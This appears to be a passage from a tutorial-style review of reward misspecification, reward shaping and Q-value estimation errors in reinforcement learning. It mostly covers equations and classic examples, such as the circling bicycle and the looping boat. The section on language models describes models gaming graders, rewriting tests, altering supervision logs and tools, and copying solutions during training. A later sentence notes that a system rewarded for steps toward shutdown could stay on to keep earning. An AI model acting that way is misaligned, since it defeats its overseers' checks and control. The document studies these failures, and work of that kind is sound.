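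McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that a reward model can fail even on the task it was made for. They took reward models trained alongside one agent and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents often failed to learn the intended behaviour. A new agent may pass through states that the first one never visited during the reward model's training.

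Designers can keep updating the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that have become more likely. This improved results in summarisation and chat. But the method requires knowing how likely each answer was under the original model, and reweighting can't help with kinds of answers missing from the data.

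### When does a bad outcome become a catastrophe?

None of these results distinguishes a disappointing policy from a disastrous one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect if the world follows a course that has nothing to do with human preferences. (Formally, it is the value of the simplest random course of events that is independent of those preferences.) For a number η from 0 to 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

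V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

If the baseline is 1 and the orthogonal value is −7, policy D's true reward of −5 is 0.75-catastrophic, because it is 6 points below the baseline and the orthogonal value is 8 points below. A robot that knocks over a vase also scores below the baseline, but only slightly.

Their main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city before an AI arrives to help. Setting every block in the world at random would destroy the city. That would be much worse than having no helper, but better than an enemy building whatever the player most detested. The scale measures how far an agent undoes what people have achieved, not how likely it is to do so.

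The scale makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. What counts as simplest also depends on the programming language used to describe events. The researchers argue that any common language would give a similar answer in Minecraft, but have not proved this in general.

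*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when a proxy leads to such outcomes. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome but not the actions that led to it. These let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also put no limits on the method.

The lower reference point is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent pursues an unrelated goal. For example, an extremely capable humanoid robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. The upper reference point is the highest expected true reward for a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, would probably fall over. The designer picks a safety threshold between these two points.

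Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain for expected performance to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, where the average is over the environments the designer considers possible. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus an allowance for variation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits of information. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

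A small p matters so much because the designer fixes the proxy reward before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. The agent then finds out which are possible and brings about the one with the highest score. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the highest-scoring possible outcome may be about a billion places down the ranking, and the proxy has to be right about most of the outcomes above it.

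The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, p is the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome.

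The argument that p may stay just as small relies on the outcomes in a group being possible or impossible together. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to about 4,000. Whether the theorem is alarming in practice depends largely on how well a reward model can generalise, which the theorem doesn't settle.

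The result also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy, which current training doesn't achieve, and that the designer never revises the reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to systems with frozen weights, which no longer optimise anything explicitly but may behave as if they did.

### What do the remedies cost?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised by some limited amount, does better than an uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem gives no way to find the right amount of optimisation or to predict how large the improvement will be.

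*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy qualifies if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches, so it can be badly wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

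Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close enough to the base policy guarantees an improvement. One can derive such a bound by measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy and writing c for their correlation. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − c². Let χ² (chi-squared) be the average squared relative change in how often each action occurs in each state. A change of this size can raise the average error by at most √((1 − c²)χ²), and the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward:

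true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c

When c is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. If χ² rises to 4, the proxy gain must exceed 1.2 before the bound guarantees any true gain.

The usual penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. A driver who makes a single wrong turn onto a highway changes only one action, but everything that follows is new. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in RLHF, this gave higher true reward than the usual penalty.

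The drawback is that the agent can't move far from what the base policy already does. If the best treatment for a patient is one that no doctor has tried, a policy tied to doctors' current practice is unlikely to find it. The designer also needs another network to estimate the change in occupancy, and some idea of how closely the optimised reward correlates with a true reward that is hard to measure.

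Another approach is to trust the proxy less where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several Q-networks, collects several reward judgements for each action, and gives the reward less weight where the networks or the judges disagree. In tests with simulated judges, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid environments and also worked in simulated robots.

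Singha's method assumes that the networks disagree more where their errors are larger. This assumption can fail with a sensor like Osei's, which always reads a covered patch as clean, because every network trained on its readings would learn the same mistake. The method also requires more networks and more judgements, and it makes the agent avoid good actions that are unfamiliar.

Constraints, such as a ban on covering dirt, don't depend on disagreement. But Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Pan's traffic agent would have needed a rule against stopping on the ramp, which few designers would think to write before seeing that behaviour.

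The remaining option is to keep correcting the reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of and receive feedback as it acts. This would avoid their theorem's assumption of a fixed reward. But it takes people's time for as long as the system runs, and some harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake.

### Reward hacking in language models

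Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey how these problems appear in current systems. They divide reward hacking into four levels, according to what the model exploits:

- **Surface features.** The model writes longer, more polite or more flattering answers because these tend to score well.
- **Reasoning.** It guesses an answer and makes up a justification, which a checker that looks only at the result can't distinguish from real work.
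- **The judge.** It takes advantage of the blind spots of the person or model that grades it.
- **The environment.** It rewrites tests, or changes the logs and tools that people use to supervise it.

The fourth level applies mainly to agents. For example, GLM-5.2 copied solutions from GitHub during training. So automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they don't remove the problem.

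Wang and colleagues hypothesise that compression explains all four levels. A score reduces many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Wang and colleagues also suggest that models and judges can adapt to each other during training and develop shared blind spots. The hypothesis fits the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, but it doesn't predict how often a given model will cheat.

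How badly it turns out seems to depend heavily on the grader. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, adjusted to match how often such answers are correct. The researchers used it to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with known answers, which they hid from the judge. They could therefore compare the reward with the truth for all 25,600 answers in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's real accuracy throughout, and answers grew longer without receiving more reward. However, the run lasted only 100 training steps, and a larger model trained for longer might still have found answers that the judge overrates.

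## What happens when progress towards a goal is rewarded like the goal itself?

One common flaw in proxy rewards comes from trying to help the agent learn. A reward that matches the intended objective exactly often comes only at the end, for example as 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that designers therefore often use trial and error to find a denser reward to replace it. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a survey in which 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward this way.

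Many of these denser rewards include reward shaping, which means extra reward for intermediate steps. But an intermediate step is usually valuable only because of what it leads to. In the corridor example, being at B is worth 9 because the 10 points at C come next. V and Q represent this kind of value. If the designer puts it in r instead, and the environment lets the agent stay at B or return to it, the agent can collect the reward for B repeatedly without ever going on to C.

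### The bicycle, the boat and the car

Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. (Some later accounts describe it as circling the goal.) It earned reward on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

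*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, although they were part of the game's own score and the researchers hadn't added them. That score presumably worked for human players because they wanted to win the race anyway.

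Progress bonuses can also go wrong when the agent doesn't go in circles. In an example from Knox, a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 point if it crashes. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Knox's team checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to not driving at all.

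### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids these problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, and it pays when it moves back.

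Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, compare the two kinds of bonus on a simple bicycle ride. Four places lie in a row before the goal. Each move between them has a reward of -1, the last move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The plain bonus adds 3 to each forward move between the four places, but nothing to the last move into the goal. The potential-based bonus comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places and 9 for the goal.

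| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | One move forward and back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| With plain bonus | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| With potential-based bonus | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

The plain bonus makes every detour add a point, so riding back and forth forever scores higher than reaching the goal. With the potential-based bonus, a detour subtracts 2 points, as it did originally.

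The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and every later term up to the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the path ends in a state with a potential of 0, or goes on for ever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, that leaves −Φ(s₀). The bonuses therefore change the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, whatever the agent does on the way. Averaging over paths gives, for any policy,

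Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the equation holds for every policy. A plain progress bonus has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones.

Designers can easily leave γ out of the formula by mistake. If a designer with γ = 0.9 rewards the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), then moving from a potential of 0 to 3 and back earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and the agent can repeat the trip for ever. Designers can also easily give final states the wrong potential. If a task can end in more than one way, every ending needs the same potential, normally 0. Suppose the car's potential is the number of stretches it has covered, and drops to 0 when the drive ends. A crash after four stretches then takes away 1 point for the crash and 4 points for the lost potential,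 so the drive scores −1 in total, which is worse than staying parked. An episode cut short by a turn limit needs the same final potential, because otherwise the agent keeps the potential of the state it stopped in.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that does not come from a potential may change the best policy in some environment. A designer can therefore rely on such a reward only by knowing more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that the bonus must come from a potential even if it has to leave the best policy unchanged in only a much smaller set of environments.

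### What makes a good potential?

The ideal potential is the best policy's value function, V*. In the corridor, this gives A a potential of 8.1, B 9, C 10 and the end 0. The shaped reward for walking from A to B is then 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and the rewards for the next two steps are also 0. The shaped reward for taking the point at A is 1 − 8.1 = −7.1. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate reward shows which action is best.

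A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of it may be enough to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that each step brings the agent about 0.8 cells closer to the goal, so their potential for a cell eight steps from the goal was −8/0.8 = −10. A bad estimate can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

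Designers can put their guess about progress into the agent's initial Q-values instead of its reward. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them that starts with the potentials as its Q-values. A hint about progress is therefore a first guess at Q, which experience can correct if it is wrong. The agent can't correct a wrong reward this way because it has nothing else to check the reward against.

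Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, even if that reward is flawed. It could not have fixed the boat's behavior, because the underlying reward included nothing for finishing the race. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, and a neural network trained with a bonus may settle on a different imperfect policy than one trained without it. Knox warns that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner stores its values in a table.

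Few designers seem to use the method, at least for self-driving cars. Of 19 papers that Knox's team reviewed, 13 used reward shaping. Of the eight of those that the team examined in full, none used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward.

### How a small bonus can cause a large loss

One might expect a modest bonus for progress to do only modest harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this is wrong, with an example that has only three states:

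- **The common state** has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- **The middle state** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- **The goal** has a large reward M, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst policy is to go to the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

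Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1 because it is on the way to the goal. Under this proxy, the intended policy earns 21 points every 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there for ever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any proxy reward above about 0.198 for the middle state, which is 1% of the reward at the goal, would have the same effect.

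The bonus can be so small because the agent can spend less than 1% of its time at the goal. A reward of 20 there adds only about 0.2 to the average, while the agent can collect a reward in the middle state at every step.

Marklund and colleagues call this error conflating reward and value, and they measure it by how much of V the proxy mixes into r. Because the aim here is average reward, V measures how far later rewards exceed or fall short of the best average. If we set V to 0 in the common state, it is 18.6 in the middle state and 19.8 at the goal. A proxy made of 90% r and 10% V gives the middle state 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, almost the same as the bonus above. A little over 6% V in the mix would be enough to trap the agent.

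They prove that the same thing happens for any fixed share of V, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. With a share of 1%, for example, their proof covers every case with M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300.

The theorem applies only to this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
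- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Potential-based shaping would remove the problem here. If the designer treated V as a potential, the agent would gain 18.6 for entering the middle state but nothing more for staying there, so it would still lose 1 point with each further step.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

Designers who learn the reward from people's comparisons may unintentionally conflate reward and value. People usually compare short clips of behaviour, and the standard method assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. Van Roy illustrates the problem with two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The robot moves towards the treasure in only one clip and reaches it in neither. Both clips therefore have a partial return of 0, and the method predicts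 that people will choose between them at random, but most people would prefer the one in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

Marklund and colleagues work out what the method then learns. Suppose people judge a clip by its reward plus the value V of the state where it ends. They compare two one-step clips that start in the same state s₀ and end in s₁ and s₁′. They choose the first with probability

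σ(r(s₀) + V(s₁) − r(s₀) − V(s₁′)) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

where σ is the function, used earlier for reward models, that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The reward r(s₀) has dropped out. The method looks for a proxy r̂ for which σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)) matches these choices, and with enough data it finds one that equals V plus a constant. In the three-state example, the learned rewards would be 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the middle state then earns 18.6 per step, against about 0.4 for the intended policy. With longer clips, the proxy is a mixture of r and V rather than V alone, but the example shows that a mixture can be just as harmful.

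One remedy is to assume instead that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. Van Roy describes a version that learns r and V together on this assumption. It requires varied clips, because only V can be learned from one-step clips like those above.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report several effects of this kind in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The reward came from a model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the game's score, and in the rest human contractors made them.

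Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors seem to have preferred clips in which the agent was exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless movements instead of exploring. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent was then sometimes rewarded for letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

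The best-known case comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. They explain this as conflation, since the top rung is treated like a goal but is valuable only because it leads to the key. The game also meets both of their conditions: the agent can stay on the rung for any length of time, but it can't keep returning to the goal.

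Their explanation may be incomplete. The agent seems to come from an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. The frozen models were probably trained on the program's comparisons, and the program counted only points actually scored, so it would not have favoured a clip because the agent was about to score. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that exploits of this kind can also arise because the model learns only roughly when the reward arrives. If the clips that show the agent getting the key also show it at the top of the ladder, the model may assign some of the reward to the ladder. Both causes produce a reward for the step before the goal, but the second can do so even if no one judges clips by where they lead.

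Ibarz and colleagues found that in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on a frozen reward model did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. With the frozen model, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued, clips of agents exploiting the reward model soon appeared in comparisons and were judged worse, so the model stopped rewarding that behavior. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

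### Is it better to learn the advantage?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, reach a milder conclusion. They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions were than the best available. For example, if each step on a grid gives a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return (total reward) of −2. But the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second leaves the agent four steps further from the goal than the first does. Knox and several of the same colleagues had earlier found that regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does.

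The regret of an action is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. If people choose by regret, a reward model trained in the standard way therefore learns the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, only if it always chooses a best action. This holds for any γ. Averaged over chance outcomes, the rewards equal those from potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, such as the 0 and −7.1 in the corridor.

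Learning V can be disastrous while learning the advantage is harmless, even though the two accounts of human judgement are similar. Both predict the same choice between two clips that start in the same state and have the same length, if chance plays no part. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' proxy gives each state a reward, whereas an advantage belongs to an action in a state. Under the proxy, the agent keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays in a promising state. Under the advantage, in the three-state example, moving on from the middle state is worth 0 and staying there is worth −1.19.

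Ibarz and colleagues' reward model was closer to the dangerous kind. It scored four consecutive game frames and did not take the agent's action as an input, because adding the action had not improved performance.

A learned advantage is also less safe than an exact one, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't reveal the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every action's score leaves the difference between two clips' totals unchanged. On the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2, so going back and forth loses 2 points. If the learned scores are all too high by 1.1, the same trip gains 0.2 points, and without discounting the agent does best by never finishing. If the scores are too low, the agent may end the task as soon as it can, even by failing.

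Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared agents trained on the learned advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop on the grid had a positive or negative total learned advantage, and whether the best policy ends the task.

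Knox and colleagues found a partial remedy in letting some clips run past the end of the task, where nothing more happens. This pushes the highest score in each state towards 0, though not all the way. On average, mistaking the advantage for a reward did little harm, and agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward. But the researchers warn that the mistake often leaves agents with an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task.

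### Scores for a chatbot's answers

Knox and colleagues think that the same interpretation fits the reward models used for chatbots, where each answer in a conversation is an action. RLHF normally trains the model to maximise the score of each answer separately, as if γ were 0 from one turn to the next. This would ignore everything later in the conversation if the score were an ordinary reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because the people who compared the answers have already taken into account what each would lead to. The program is the same under both interpretations. The second would help explain why RLHF works so well, but it relies on people judging the future correctly.

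It also suggests that developers should be careful about adding up such scores over a long interaction. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts may learn to reward the short exercises. A cured patient brings no more reward because they no longer need the therapist, so the policy with the highest total reward may repeat the short exercises and never move on. Marklund and colleagues note that a provider could fix this problem after noticing it, but the policy might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

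The same reasoning applies to a system whose task is to shut itself down. If it earns reward for each step towards shutdown, it may have an incentive to stay on and keep taking such steps.

Within a single answer, each token is a step as well. The optimal policy under the KL penalty, as explained earlier, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β) and rescales. We can split this factor into one for each token. For any unfinished text s, let V(s) be β times the logarithm of the average of e^(R/β) over all the ways in which the starting model might complete it. The optimal policy then satisfies

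β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text after adding token a. The right-hand side is a potential-based bonus with γ = 1. Over a whole answer the terms cancel, and what remains is the answer's score minus V for the prompt.

Suppose that β is 1, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The model first picks a good or a bad method with equal probability. The good method leads to a correct answer half the time and the bad method never does. V is then 0.36 at the start, 0.62 after the good method and 0 after the bad one. Choosing the good method therefore earns a credit of 0.26. Completing it correctly adds 0.38, and making a mistake subtracts 0.62. The optimal policy contains these separate credits even if people compared only whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues develop this idea in "From r to Q*" (2024), which interprets a language model trained on preferences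 as a quality function for tokens. In a real model, the accuracy of the credits depends on how close training has come to the optimum.

### Rewarding single steps of reasoning

Developers can also reward the steps of an answer directly, as DeepSeek did before abandoning the method. Even if a judge assesses every step perfectly, the results depend heavily on how those judgements are converted into rewards.

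Suppose a judge can tell, after each step, how likely the model is to reach the right answer. At the start the chance is 40%. A useful step raises it to 70%. The model then repeats the step in other words, makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 20%, and corrects it, which brings the chance back to 70%. The table shows three ways of rewarding these steps.

| Reward for each step | Useful step | Repetition | Mistake | Correction | Total |
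|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after the step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Rise in the chance, ignoring falls | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Change in the chance | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The useful step alone would have earned 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 under the three methods, respectively. With the first method, which uses V as a reward, the model gains by padding its answer. With the second, it gains by making mistakes and correcting them, much as the bicycle-riding agent gained by riding in circles. With the third, the model gains nothing from the extra steps, because the change in the chance of success is a potential-based bonus.

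If a program also checks the final answer, and the potential drops to 0 at the end, the judge doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors cancel. If the judge's estimates change during training, the program must subtract the same number when the model leaves a step as it added when the model arrived there. *Calculus on MDPs* rederives an earlier extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time.

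Because the bonuses cancel, they can't help a method that uses only an answer's total reward. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and the bonuses shift all their totals by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. The bonuses make a difference only if the method credits each step with the rewards that come after it. With γ = 1, those rewards add up to the final score minus the judge's estimate at that point. An advantage computed from the full return subtracts a critic's estimate in the same way, so the judge is acting as a critic.

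Sometimes a designer wants the steps themselves to be sound, for instance so that people can check the reasoning. Soundness is then part of the intended objective, so its reward should not cancel out. But rewarding every sound step would still encourage the model to add unnecessary steps. Penalizing every unsound step would avoid that, though it might teach the model to write down fewer steps.

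## How accurately does the learned Q predict long-run reward?

Even if the reward matches the intended objective exactly, the agent acts on a learned estimate of Q, which may be wrong. Even small random errors can matter in Q-learning. They often don't cancel out, because the algorithm keeps selecting the highest estimates and using them as targets for other estimates.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

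Suppose that ten actions in a state are all worth exactly 0, and that a network's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the target in deep Q-learning uses the highest of the ten, which averages about 1.54. With two actions, the highest would average about 0.56, because there are fewer chances of a large positive error.

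The excess then carries over to earlier states. With γ at 0.9, the target for the previous state is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. If that state also has ten equally good actions with noisy estimates, taking the highest adds another 1.54. In a task that never ends, the estimates would settle about 14 points too high at γ = 0.9 and about 150 too high at γ = 0.99.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that errors from any source can cause overestimation, including those from a network too simple to fit the true values. Overestimation does no harm if it raises the value of every action equally. In practice, the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping also carries mistakes in their ranking back to the estimates for earlier states.

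Their remedy adapts an earlier method, Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other scores it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the score of the chosen action in the example averages 0 instead of 1.54. DQN already has a second network, the older copy that it uses for targets, so the new version, Double DQN, needs only a small change to the target:

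r + γQ(s′, a*; w⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a′; w)

DQN overestimated long-run reward in all 49 Atari games tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. In Pong, however, DQN played perfectly despite overestimating slightly.

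Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation. It still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games because its second network is a delayed copy of the first and shares many of its errors. They instead trained two Q-functions, each of which scores the actions the other picks. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. But reducing overestimation doesn't always lead to better decisions. The two Q-functions shared most of their layers, and fully separate networks reduced overestimation further, and often underestimated, but played slightly worse.

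### How estimates can run away

A different problem can make errors grow without limit. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain it with a classic example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. An agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there for a long time. Every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The program estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w, where w is its only weight.

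If w is 1 and γ is 0.9, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an update there raises w. But raising w to 1.1 also raises the target to 1.98, and the gap between target and estimate grows from 0.8 to 0.88. If the program updates only state 1 and γ is above 0.5, w grows without limit.

Updates at state 2 push w back down, because the estimate there is 2 and the target is only 1.8. An agent that learns from its current behaviour spends most of its time in state 2, so it makes many of these updates and w shrinks to 0. The estimates grow without limit if state 2 appears too rarely in the training data.

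Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation.** States share weights, so an update for one changes the estimates for others.
- **Bootstrapping.** The targets contain the program's own estimates.
- **Off-policy learning.** The data come from a different policy than the one whose value the program is learning.

The instability in the example requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. A table would fix it by storing the two values separately, a full observed return by giving a target of 0, and data from the current policy by including state 2 often enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning meets all three conditions. Murphy attributes the instability to the lack of a fixed objective. Gradient descent moves toward lower values of a fixed loss, but with bootstrapping the loss function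 changes after every step.

To see how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run's estimates grew without limit, but they passed 100 in 94% of the runs that used one-step targets and had neither a target network nor the double correction. Adding up ten observed rewards before bootstrapping cut this to 21%. Estimates often climbed above a million and later returned to a plausible range. Runs with impossible estimates tended to score worse, though some still ranked the actions accurately enough to play well.

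### A low TD error can hide a large Q error

An estimate of a million is easy to recognise as wrong. Smaller errors are harder to find, because the designer seldom knows the true Q. The program does measure the TD error, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a poor substitute. Let Δ be the Q error, meaning how far an estimate lies above the true value. If chance plays no part, then

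size of TD error = |Δ(now) − γΔ(next)|

If γ is 0.99 and every Q estimate is 100 too high, the TD error is only 100 − 99 = 1. If the errors instead alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 from one step to the next, the TD error is 0.5 + 0.495, also about 1, even though the errors in Q are 200 times smaller. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that these are the extremes, so an average TD error of 1 at this γ is compatible with an average Q error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

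Errors in the same direction cancel in the TD error, and the max operator produces errors of just this kind.

Missing data make the problem worse. In the corridor, infinitely many wrong estimates had zero loss when the buffer lacked the final step, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data lack a step that the policy might take. They also measured the effect on simulated robots, using two methods to train networks to predict a skilled policy's return. One method reduced the TD error directly, letting the gradient flow through the target, while the other held the target fixed, as DQN does. The table shows results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, with Q error given as a share of the average true value.

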